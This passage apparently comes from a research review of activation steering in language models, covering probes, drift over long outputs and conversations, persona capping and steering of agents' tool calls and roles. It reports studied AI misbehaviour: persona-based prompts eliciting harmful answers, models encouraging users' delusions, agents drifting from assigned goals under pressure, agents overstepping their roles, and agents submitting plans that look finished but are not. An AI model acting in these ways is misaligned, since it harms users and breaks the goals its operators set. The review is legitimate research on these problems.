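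Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the probes' estimates of the state became less certain. The model's actions may have become more consistent with its beliefs without its beliefs becoming more certain. But the measurement depends on a weak model of values, which predicted 29.2% of held-out actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% by chance. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two stages, so the change in fit could explain part of the drop.

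They then interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. The model's choice stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning text. When the text explicitly committed to a move, the model's choice had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

Changing the activations had much less effect than changing the text. Okcu and colleagues added a steering direction for a particular move to the last 12 or so reasoning tokens. The model chose that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as with a random direction. Replacing the entire activations at those tokens with activations from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. Adding a sentence that called the second-choice move correct always switched the answer when the model's preference for its eventual move was below 70%. When that preference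 was 95% or higher, it still switched the answer 62.5% of the time.

A sentence that names the answer is a very strong intervention, and later tokens can attend to every word of it. The steering test was also less favourable than it might seem, because the researchers chose those tokens for how well a probe there could detect how settled the decision was, which is different from which move the model preferred. They accept that other edits might work and that their failed edits do not show the model ignores the information.

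### No plan, a distributed plan or a poor probe

Sion (2026) states in *Before the Choice* that a probe's failure to find something does not show that the model lacks a representation of it. Sion's experiments tried to decode the paths that a model had not chosen. One probe was right for 2.0% of pairs, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice reached 19.5%. A later probe could have identified the chosen path and inferred the other by elimination. With that shortcut removed, accuracy was 52.1%, too close to the 50% expected by chance to be evidence that the model represented the unchosen paths. The model may still have represented them in a form that the probe missed.

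Other work has found that a model's activations can carry information about paths it does not take. In a path-finding task, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the activations shared with a correct path the model did not use and with an unrelated decoy. They shared 7.6 times as much with the unused path as with the decoy on short problems, but only 1.45 times as much on long ones. The study also found that activations carried information about decisions further ahead in path-finding than in a grammar task. How far ahead a model plans may therefore depend on what the task requires, and a weak result on one task is a poor guide to others.

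Decoding may have been weak for GPT-OSS-20B because the model had not planned a full route. It had to produce only one move before seeing the grid again, and could work out the next move then. If the model stored no route, a steering vector could not change one, though it might still change the goal or how the model chooses each move.

The failure of single-layer patching does not rule out a plan spread over several layers, since Ma and Rui's five heads had a large joint effect even though none had a measurable effect alone. The plan could also be spread over tokens, as it was over squares in the Sokoban network, but this is more limited in a language model because each token can draw only on earlier text. For example, the tokens for the top rows of a grid cannot reflect a goal further down.

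The probe is certainly part of the problem for the linear map, and may be part of the problem for the route. The route decoder used only three tokens from one layer at a time, so it would have missed anything the model stored elsewhere. Better tests would compare the route decoder with one given only the positions of the agent and goal, and use mazes with a single shortest route, so that the correct answer did not depend on choices the model had not yet made.

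A reasoning model can also write down its plan. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it assigned an average probability of 60–67% to that decision's move and 13–17% to its own original move. If the steps of a plan are in the text, the activations at any one token need only enough information to find the next step. An edit to those activations would then have to compete with a written plan that the model can reread at every later token.

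## Long outputs and long conversations

As an output gets longer, it contains more of the model's own text, which can counteract or reinforce a steering vector. Researchers use "drift" for three different things: the vector's effect may fade or grow, the quality of the text may decay because the vector is still being applied, or the model may leave its goal without any steering, which is called goal drift. A stronger vector might restore a fading effect but would make decaying text worse, and an experimenter who never runs the unsteered model may blame the vector for goal drift.

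### How small errors add up

A model that gets 99% of steps right seems reliable. But if its errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s, for a step accuracy of p:

H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of 50%, H is about 69 steps when step accuracy is 99% and 693 steps when it is 99.9%. If a steering vector lowers step accuracy from 99% to 98%, the chance of completing 100 steps falls from 37% to 13%, but the change would barely show on a benchmark of short replies.

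The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested real models by giving them a dictionary that matched words to numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning. Qwen3 32B almost always got the first turn right, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were free of mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99%, 86% of runs would have been.

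Some of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers rewrote the history to include more wrong totals, accuracy at turn 100 fell. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but less accurate after one with errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

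Dependence between mistakes can also make flawless runs more common. At an error rate of 1%, a model makes an average of one mistake per 100 steps. If the mistakes are independent, 37% of 100-step runs are flawless, but if they come in bunches of five, about 80% are. Many mistakes are also recoverable. A wrong running total makes every later total wrong, but an agent in a maze can turn back, and a letter can still be friendly with one stiff sentence. Steering toward a disposition can therefore work despite lapses that would make an ordered plan fail.

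### The effect of a vector at different positions

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tested whether a steering vector loses its effect during a long answer. The vector made Qwen3 1.7B express less doubt about its own reasoning, which also shortened its answers. Vitenko added it at every paragraph break and counted the paragraphs that began with a marker of doubt, such as "Wait". The table shows the percentage of these paragraphs at each position, with a random vector of the same length as a control.

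| Paragraph | Unsteered | Steered | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| 6–10 | 41.8 | 0.4 | 40.2 |
| 11–15 | 39.0 | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| 16–20 | 40.7 | 0.0 | 42.9 |
| 21–30 | 41.6 | 0.5 | 43.0 |
| 31–50 | 46.8 | 0.0 | 43.1 |

The effect did not fade. However, 111 of the 120 questions came from a set of school-level maths problems. Steering also shortens answers, so fewer steered answers would have reached the later rows. Finally, the count covers only English markers, so it would miss any doubts expressed in Chinese, and the steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of runs on competition problems.

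Steering acted at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer, so the table shows that repeated pushes keep working but doesn't show whether the effect of a single push lasts. To measure how long each push's effect lasted, Vitenko ran the same text of 789 steered answers through the model with and without the vector. Immediately after a steered break, the vector changed the next token's probability by a median factor of 793. At all other tokens, the median ratio between the two runs was 1.00, and 99.1% of ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2. Later tokens could attend to the altered activations, but this hardly changed the model's predictions. The vector seems to affect the same small decision separately at each break, without putting the model into a lasting state.

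Because both runs used the same words, that test could not detect any influence that passes through the words themselves. This influence may be considerable. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four, then let the model continue unsteered. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token, with less damage to general knowledge and mathematics. In one example, the brief steering made the model begin its reply with "Sorry", and it then refused the request without further steering.

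A vector for the format of the final answer, added before the model began to reason about a maths problem, still affected the answer's format. The reason is less obvious than for a refusal, which the opening word can easily explain. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether such a vector changes a persistent internal state or the generated text carries the effect forward.

They do show how a brief, strong push can replace a longer, weaker one within a single attention head. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector r with strength λ at several tokens. Adding r at just one of them has a similar effect on the head's output if its strength is

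β = λ × (total attention to the steered tokens) / (attention to the chosen token)

If the head attends equally to four steered tokens, steering only one of them takes four times the strength to have the same effect on the head's output. This match is exact only if the additions leave the attention weights unchanged. Even then, the two methods may still produce different replies, because each addition also changes the text that follows.

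Each of the five tasks required one behaviour, fixed from the start. If an agent has to change its behaviour halfway through, a steering push at the beginning could help only by starting a procedure that responds to later events. Zhu and Zhu suggest testing on tasks that need control at several stages.

A steering vector can also become easier to detect as a text gets longer. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), a classifier used to identify which vector had steered a text did little better than chance on the earliest tokens and much better on later ones. The text's activations also became more similar to the vector. But each token's activation draws on all the text before it, so evidence of the vector would accumulate even if it affected every word equally. Easier detection is therefore weak evidence that the vector's effect on behaviour grows stronger.

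### Text that decays under steering

A steering vector can keep influencing the output and still become useless if the text becomes incoherent. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a test on 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B. After the first question, each follow-up referred to earlier replies without naming their subject, so the model needed the earlier turns to answer. A reply counted as a success only if it was fluent and expressed the target concept.

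Contrastive activation addition, the mean-difference method, fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck repeating itself. A stronger method, Linear-AcT, fell from 52% to 37%. A system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, fell from 91% to 71%. Replies under the system prompt stayed fluent, so the loss came from the concept fading. The paper's own method, which steers within a subspace, scored above the system prompt by turn 20. Activation steering evidently doesn't have to decay, although the test covered only five concepts.

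The researchers had tuned every steering method on the first reply. A strength that looks safe on the first reply can be too high for a conversation, because the model stores the altered activations from earlier turns and keeps attending to them. Vitenko found no such decay within single answers. Repetition fell as the steered answers went on, and paragraphs stayed about the same length. Vitenko suggests this may be because only 3–5% of tokens were steered.

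Another option is to steer strongly at first and then reduce the strength. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes this for multi-step reasoning, where constant steering causes problems. Zhu and Zhu compared linear and exponential reductions with stopping completely after one or five tokens. Varying the strength sometimes gave more control, but it did not consistently improve both control and accuracy.

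### Models that resist steering

Sometimes a model returns to its original task while the steering vector is still pushing it away. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects. They used a feature from a sparse autoencoder to steer every generated token towards an irrelevant topic, at strengths chosen so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100.

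In one run, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate probability while a feature for body positions was active. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a reasonable explanation. The score rose from 0 for the first attempt to 75 for the second, though the second included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

Under steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of runs and improved its answer in 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved their answers in less than 1% of runs. No model restarted in 7,892 runs without steering. When the prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the 70B model restarted in 31.7% of runs and improved its answer in 14.8%. Directions made from random Wikipedia articles gave an improvement rate of 3.6%, so the result does not depend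 on sparse autoencoders.

The model might have restarted because it detected the vector, or only because its text was off topic. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took off-topic openings written under steering and gave them to the unsteered model as the start of its reply. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% in matched steered runs. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and active steering makes recovery harder.

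On-topic context accounts for only about half of the improvement in relevance after the restart. McKenzie and colleagues scored three kinds of steered text for relevance in 447 cases of recovery. Text that the model wrote from scratch scored 8.7, text that continued an ordinary on-topic passage as long as the recovered part of the original reply scored 30.4, and the model's own text after its restart scored 54.5.

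The other half could come from the wording of the correction or from some internal process that opposes the vector. Selection may also contribute, since these were cases where the model had recovered. Some evidence supports an internal contribution. Deleting 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the improvement rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while the rate was 4.2% after deleting similar random features. But some of the 26 may just help the model phrase a correction.

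McKenzie and colleagues caution against attributing the difference between models to size, because they tested only one large model and could not separate scale from architecture and training. They also counted only explicit restarts. They tried scoring silent recoveries with a judge model but did not use the scores, because the replies it rated highest averaged 8.2 out of 10 from the judge and 3.3 from a human.

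*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, goes further and predicts that steering might stop working on better models. Steering works only when it is too strong for the model to recover from but not strong enough to make it incoherent. If better models recover more easily, there could be no such strength left. The post describes a small test that steered Gemma 3 models using the difference between "owl" and "hawk" to try to make them call a caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

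Commenters objected that the test used only the simplest form of steering, and that better methods could develop alongside better models. The author also suspected that false facts are an unusually hard target, because larger models may store facts more redundantly. Da Silva and colleagues' task vectors worked reasonably well in larger models, which is some evidence against a general decline with size. Resistance may also depend on whether the vector opposes the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues deliberately used vectors that conflicted with the prompt, whereas a vector that supports the prompt's goal gives the model no off-topic text to correct.

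### Holding a persona steady

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that one direction can keep a disposition stable. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the mean-difference vector from these roles to the model's normal assistant persona. The model's position along it measures how closely the model is behaving like its usual self.

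To measure persona drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects for each model and simulated user. They then averaged the activations in each reply and computed where that average fell along the axis. The models stayed near their normal persona when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

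The model's position on the axis seems to depend more on the current subject than on any momentum from earlier turns. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. "Drift" therefore does not seem to be a gradual loss of persona that happens regardless of what the user says. In one conversation, practical questions brought Qwen back towards its assistant persona after a role-playing prompt had moved it away.

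Lu and colleagues then limited this movement with a method called activation capping. If v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed, the rule is

h' = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

For example, let v be (0, 1) and τ be 5. An activation at (2, 3) moves to (2, 5), and one at (2, 7) stays where it is. A constant vector of (0, 2) would also correct the first activation, but it would push the second to (2, 9), even though the second needed no correction. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues used essentially the same rule to raise a probe's reading on a Sokoban square. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a variant that pushes low activations past the boundary by an amount proportional to how far below it they started.

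Capping one layer was not enough, and the best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, at every token, with τ at the 25th percentile of positions recorded during the role-play. Lu and colleagues tested these settings on 1,100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by giving the model a different persona. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

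The reduction is large but incomplete. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of such prompts, so a 60% cut would leave a rate of roughly 26–35%. The result is also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the settings by their performance on these same tests. The benchmarks mostly measure single replies, so they would not detect a drop in performance that appears only in long conversations.

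The evidence from long conversations is limited to case studies. Lu and colleagues replayed several conversations in which the unsteered model had encouraged a user's delusions or isolation. With capping, the model hedged its claims about AI consciousness and suggested that the user seek support from other people. The user's messages were the same in both versions, so the comparison isolates the effect of capping but doesn't show how a real user would have reacted to the new replies. Success has to be judged by the change in what the model wrote, because the formula guarantees a value above τ at any capped layer.

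Capping suits a disposition because the same limit makes sense throughout a conversation. A cap limits how the model carries out a task, but it doesn't specify what the model should do next. In one case, the prompt gave Qwen the role of a broker of inside information. The capped model still accepted the role, but it refused the user's unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

### Losing a goal without steering

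A fair test of steering over many steps must compare the steered agent with an unsteered one that received its goal in words. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well such unsteered agents keep their goals in a simulated stock market. Each agent was instructed in a system prompt either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of its portfolio. It then received news reports and emails that pressured it towards the opposite goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score was the drop in the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2.

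All four models drifted under pressure. Scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plain statement of the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 with the emissions goal. A more forceful prompt, which called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal", nearly eliminated drift in this setting.

The task was harder when the agent had to pursue profit until its fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens of earlier activity. In the hardest runs, though, it sometimes failed to sell the wrong stocks it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. A constant vector for either goal would not solve this problem, because it would give the same push before and after the switch.

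Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted because their instructions were far back in the text. They replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, and most drift scores fell sharply. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier actions with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. They conclude that agents imitate the pattern of their own past behaviour. The second test is only suggestive, because most of its correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant, and an agent that copied the random strings would get the maximum score without adopting the other goal.

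In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude generally identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

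In a harder version, the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted after a 32-step phase with a different goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most others invested new money correctly but kept the old agent's stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the agent was told in the prompt to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held. Their score measures the current portfolio, so an agent that makes only correct purchases can still score badly if it never sells. When the prompt omitted the explicit instruction about existing stocks, GPT-5 mini no longer recovered fully after taking over.

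A model's own history could have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to lowering emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

Inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to order a queue of patients. Only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over from a drifted agent. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for ambiguity than managing a portfolio. The agents were told to put insured patients first but were pressured to treat the most severely ill first, so a high drift score means disobedience, not necessarily worse judgement.

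## Agents acting over many steps

An agent chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, so a steering vector has to keep working as the situation changes. Most researchers who steer agents have measured something simpler, such as how often the agent uses its tools, rather than success at a structured goal.

### Acting or asking

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tried to steer five traits of an agent running on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (roughly, willingness to try uncertain approaches) and deference. The model has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Yap made pairs of prompts, one meant to bring out much of a trait and the other little, and trained a linear probe to tell them apart using sparse autoencoder features. Yap then multiplied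 the probe's weights by the autoencoder's decoder matrix to get a steering vector.

The agent then worked through 50 scenarios, such as coding and research tasks. It could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question, and it had at most five turns. With one unsteered condition and 35 steered ones, this made 1,800 runs. Yap reports the results as Cohen's d:

d = (steered average − unsteered average) / (typical standard deviation within a condition)

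A d of 1 means that steering moved the average by about as much as runs normally differ. Without steering, the agent averaged 0.30 independent tool calls per run (all calls except questions to the user). With the autonomy vector at strength 2, it averaged 2.10. The standard deviations were 0.85 and 2.14, which give a pooled standard deviation of 1.63 and a d of about 1.1. Yap reports a d of 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.43. Questions to the user fell from 78% of all tool calls to 5%.

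A bigger rise in the average can come with a smaller d. At strength 3, the vector for tool eagerness raised independent calls to 4.00 per run, but its d was only 0.39. The number of calls must have varied enormously between runs, and a few runs probably made most of them. Under the tool vector, 88% of calls were web searches, while the autonomy vector produced code and searches in similar numbers.

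Yap could not steer persistence, measured as the number of turns the agent took. At strength 2, the persistence vector made runs shorter (d = −0.52), and stronger settings stopped the agent asking questions without making it do anything else. Persistence is the trait closest to pursuing a long task, but a limit of five turns leaves little room to show it, and its probe was the least accurate of the five probes. The risk calibration vector also never made the agent more active, but a weak probe cannot explain that failure, because the risk calibration probe was as accurate as the one for tool eagerness at the same layer.

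All five vectors, including the one for deference, made the agent ask the user less. The vectors were nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarities of at most 0.086. Yap concludes that several different directions lead to the same dominant tendency to act rather than ask.

The measures weaken this conclusion. A run counts as autonomous if it contains no question to the user and as deferential if it contains one, so the two scores are a single measurement. An agent that does nothing also counts as autonomous, which probably explains why the persistence and risk vectors had larger effects on autonomy (d = 1.29 for both) than the autonomy vector did (0.94). The number of independent calls is a better check, and only the autonomy, tool and deference vectors clearly raised it. The low cosines are also hard to interpret because most of the vectors came from different layers. Yap tested only one model,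 and counting tool calls does not show whether the agent finished its tasks.

### When the agent decides

A language model reads its prompt (prefill) and then writes tokens one at a time (decoding). Yap applied the autonomy vector at strength 2 in each phase separately. The effect on independent calls was 1.01 with steering in both phases, 0.61 in prefill alone, and a statistically insignificant 0.02 in decoding alone. Yap infers that the model commits to acting or asking while it reads the prompt.

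Steering only during decoding does not change the activation at the last prompt token, which determines the first token of the reply. In many models, a tool call opens with a special token, so the first token may already settle whether the model calls a tool or replies in text.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, located this choice in Qwen3 8B. They wrote pairs of coding prompts that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept 500 pairs in which the model called a tool for one verb and answered in text for the other. They computed a mean-difference vector from 300 of these pairs, at the last prompt token in layer 24. Adding the vector only at that token always produced a tool call on the other 200 pairs, and subtracting it always prevented one.

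Control was weaker in the middle of realistic runs. Gong and colleagues used customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench, a test in which an agent solves telecom problems, with 16 to 43 tools available and at least 5,000 tokens of context. They applied the vector, without recomputing it, at 200 points where the model would have called a tool and 200 where it would have replied in text. Subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of the calls, and adding it turned 70.0% of the text replies into calls. A random vector of the same length changed 1.5% of the calls and none of the text replies. The average success rate over the two directions ranged from 48% to 85% across seven models.

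Gong and colleagues found that the instructions for formatting a tool call make the model very likely to produce one. With the full prompt and a neutral request, the average probability of a call was 0.85, and it fell almost to zero when they deleted the formatting instructions. Verbs like "discuss" activate features that suppress the call, and the vector works mostly by counteracting those features. The researchers did not test whether the resulting calls used the right tool or helped complete the task. A call forced when the agent should have answered the customer could easily be a mistake.

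More tool calls can help when a model searches too little. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu et al., 2026) ranked a few thousand questions by how likely a model was to open a tool call, then made a mean-difference vector from the highest and lowest groups. In Qwen3 4B, steering with this vector at strength 2 raised the share of questions that led to a call from 7% to 82%, and strength −2 reduced it to zero. On questions about obscure facts, accuracy rose from 29% without searches to 56% with about 1.1 searches per question.

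The steered model still usually chose a suitable tool. It used the calculator for 99% of its calls on arithmetic problems and Python for 90% of its calls on puzzles about words and dates. The vector therefore changed how readily the model acted, but the model still chose the action. Increasing the steering strength did not improve that choice, and at high strengths some models wrote malformed calls or named tools that did not exist.

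### Choosing a different tool

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tried to control which tool a model calls. They made a mean-difference vector for each pair of tools, using two or three requests per tool. Adding this vector at the last prompt token could, for example, make the model call the calendar when asked about the weather. With 15 invented tools, the method produced the intended tool in 56–78% of 210 ordered pairs, depending on the model. Random vectors succeeded in at most three pairs.

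Steering at the last layer can change only the first token of the tool's name. The model then completes the name as it normally would, so steering could not switch between two tools whose names both began with "get". This problem worsened with more tools, and success in the three models tested fell from 63–75% with 15 tools to 20–25% with 150. In most failures, the model began with the right word but completed the wrong name. In the middle layers, steering switched more calls than a direction made from the output weights for the tools' names, so it did more than raise the score of a word.

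The vectors did not distinguish between closely related tools. Every attempt to switch between "send email" and "send message" failed. On a list of real programming interfaces, steering usually reached the right domain, such as finance, but reached the right interface in only about a third of pairs. A vector averaged over the whole domain succeeded and failed on exactly the same pairs, so the original vector carried no usable information about the particular interface.

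Wu and colleagues also failed to steer the value of an argument, the information that a call passes to its tool. Their vectors could select one of the tools listed in the prompt, but an agent also needs to control argument values to send a message to one named person rather than another.

### A vector for each task

In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested steering on complete tasks. Their four benchmarks were ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text; WebShop, a simulated online shop; ScienceWorld, a virtual school laboratory; and BabyAI, a grid world. Unlike the tool-call experiments, these benchmarks required the agent to keep acting until it finished the task, for up to 50 turns in ALFWorld.

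The method builds its vectors from the agent's own past attempts, 16 for each training task. It makes two kinds of comparison:

- It pairs a successful attempt with a failed attempt at the same task, and records the activation at the last token of each.
- Within a failed attempt, it compares steps that repeated a command or caused an error with the remaining steps, averaging the activations over the tokens in each group.

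When a new task arrives, a text search finds the eight most similar training tasks. For a task about heating an egg, it might find others about heating food. The method pools the stored pairs for these tasks, removes what the good and bad activations share, and takes the direction along which they vary most. It normally uses comparisons between whole attempts, but switches to comparisons between steps when the similar tasks took unusually long. It then adds this vector at three layers for every token the agent writes, lowering the strength when the vector would change the next-token probabilities too much.

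The table shows the average over the four benchmarks. ALFWorld is scored by success rate and the other three by average reward, all on a 100-point scale. "Advice" is a set of general written guidelines, and a "workflow" is a written sequence of steps taken from earlier tasks.

| Method | MiniCPM3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 22.60 | 28.14 | 30.63 |
| One vector, contrastive activation addition | 18.58 | 16.84 | 22.79 |
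| One vector, Mass-Mean | 24.71 | 26.04 | 31.89 |
| Vector for each task | 28.87 | 31.39 | 36.32 |
| Written advice | 28.53 | 29.86 | 31.84 |
| Written workflow | 32.68 | 34.23 | 37.90 |
| Task vector and workflow | 34.47 | 37.60 | 41.89 |

A single vector made for the whole dataset with contrastive activation addition lowered the average in all three models. Zhao and colleagues argue that a fixed average cannot capture skills that take several steps. But Mass-Mean also uses one vector for the whole dataset, and it raised the average in two models. How the vector is made evidently matters too, so choosing it by task may not account for the whole gain.

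This table gives mixed evidence about linear steering. A vector that stayed the same throughout a task helped agents finish it, raising Qwen3 4B's success rate in ALFWorld from 30.6% to 40.3%. It also helped agents that already had a workflow, raising their success rate from 53.0% to 61.2%. But a written workflow alone beat the task vector on average in every model, and the vector worked only with a retrieval system that chose it according to the task.

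The task vector helped more in ALFWorld than in ScienceWorld. In ScienceWorld, where experiments depend on strict procedures, it changed the three models' scores by only 1.4, −0.2 and 1.1 points, while the workflow added 3.2, 5.2 and 4.6. In ALFWorld, the vector added between 7 and 17 points, perhaps because agents there fail by searching badly or repeating themselves. Zhao and colleagues' analysis fits this explanation, since in one task the vectors strengthened features for systematic searching and weakened one for declaring the task finished too early.

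They also describe an agent that had to put two CDs in a safe but could carry only one at a time. When given a workflow, the agent tried to pick up the second CD, acted as if it had succeeded, and repeatedly tried to put the missing CD in the safe. The steered agent delivered the first CD and went back for the second. This is one selected example, but it shows how a constant vector could help with an ordered task. The agent still reads the result of each action and chooses the next one, so the vector may only need to keep it from getting stuck. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their vector cannot shift between behaviours at different stages of a task.

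### Keeping agents to their roles

In a multi-agent system, a program can set the order of the work by passing the task from one agent to the next, so each agent needs to do only its own part. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used steering in *Mind Your Own Role* to stop agents from doing one another's jobs, as when a code reviewer rewrites the code instead of commenting on it.

For each role, they computed a steering vector v as the difference in mean activations between the same subtasks run with and without the role's instructions. They also trained a linear probe to estimate the probability p that the agent was overstepping its role. At each decoding step they added αpv, so the steering grew stronger as the estimated probability rose.

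The method was tested on 1,200 software tasks. The table gives results for ChatDev, a system that simulates a software company, with Qwen2.5 7B playing every role. A model judge counted the replies that overstepped. Quality is an average of scores for completeness, consistency and whether the program runs.

| Method | Overstepping replies | Quality | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role instructions only | 987 | 0.755 | 341 |
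| Examples added to the prompt | 389 | 0.813 | 294 |
| Judge each reply and retry | 257 | 0.811 | 461 |
| Low-rank adapter | 196 | 0.830 | 228 |
| Steering scaled by the probe | 132 | 0.838 | 211 |
| Steering at constant strength | 93 | 0.821 | 207 |

Constant steering prevented the most overstepping but led to worse software than steering scaled by the probe. Yang, Li and colleagues saw it occasionally cause meaningless text when the agent had been doing its job properly.

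In this experiment, steering worked during decoding, whereas Yap found no effect at that stage. The two results are compatible because a reviewer can start with proper comments and begin rewriting code near the end of its reply. In one example, the probe's estimate began to rise before the reviewer overstepped, so there was time to intervene. The two models also have different architectures, and Yap suggests that the recurrent layers in Qwen 3.5 carry a decision forward from the prompt.

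This is the strongest result for steering in a long collaborative task. However, the instructions defining each role stayed in the prompt, and the vector came from the effect of those same instructions, so steering strengthened a goal that the prompt already gave the agent.

### A vector against a written plan

Agents often stop too early. *Polished but Unresolved* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) studied travel-planning agents that submitted plans which looked finished but broke some of the user's requirements. In Qwen3 14B, a linear probe could distinguish these premature submissions from good submissions and from steps where the agent usefully carried on. It scored the premature submission higher in about 92% of comparisons.

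The researchers then intervened at the same decision points with vectors and with text. They made three versions of a vector for premature submission and subtracted each during the first tokens of the agent's next action. The agent carried on in 28% of risky cases without intervention and in 35–41% with a vector subtracted. Adding a list of unmet requirements instead raised this to 70%. A list matching unmet requirements to next actions gave 78%, and both lists together gave 87%.

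The researchers prepared the text from annotations that the agent did not have, which gave it an unfair advantage. In their practical system, the agent wrote its own summary and next steps, and the difference became smaller. On a 100-point measure of plan quality, the unaided agent scored 19.0. The score rose to 19.9 with steering alone, 21.4 with written organisation alone, and 22.6 with a combination of the two. The combination used the vector when the probe showed a moderate risk of stopping early, and asked for a written summary when the risk was high. Even with the combination, the agent never met all the requirements of any task.

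The lists could specify whether the agent should check the hotel or the train, which a vector that delays submission cannot do. With both lists, the share of cases in which the agent promptly worked on an unmet requirement rose from 8% to 85%. Such details seem to explain why text did better in this experiment and in Zhao and colleagues' comparison but not in the experiment on roles, where the agents already had the relevant instructions.

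### Written subgoals and supervising agents

Written instructions can also change while an agent works. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway through nearly half of its runs on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Breaking the goal into written subgoals during the run raised the success rate of Gemini models by about ten percentage points. The gain was much larger for Gemma 3 12B, whose success rate rose from 6.4% to 43.0%, but this required changing the model through reinforcement learning, with subgoals as intermediate rewards.

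In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a second model to supervise an agent. At each step of a search task, the supervisor makes a single prediction to estimate how much an intervention could change the outcome. If the estimate is high enough, it reasons about the problem and writes an instruction to the agent. The supervisor was meant to correct problems like that of one agent, which had already found the actress it needed but kept searching for information about the same film.

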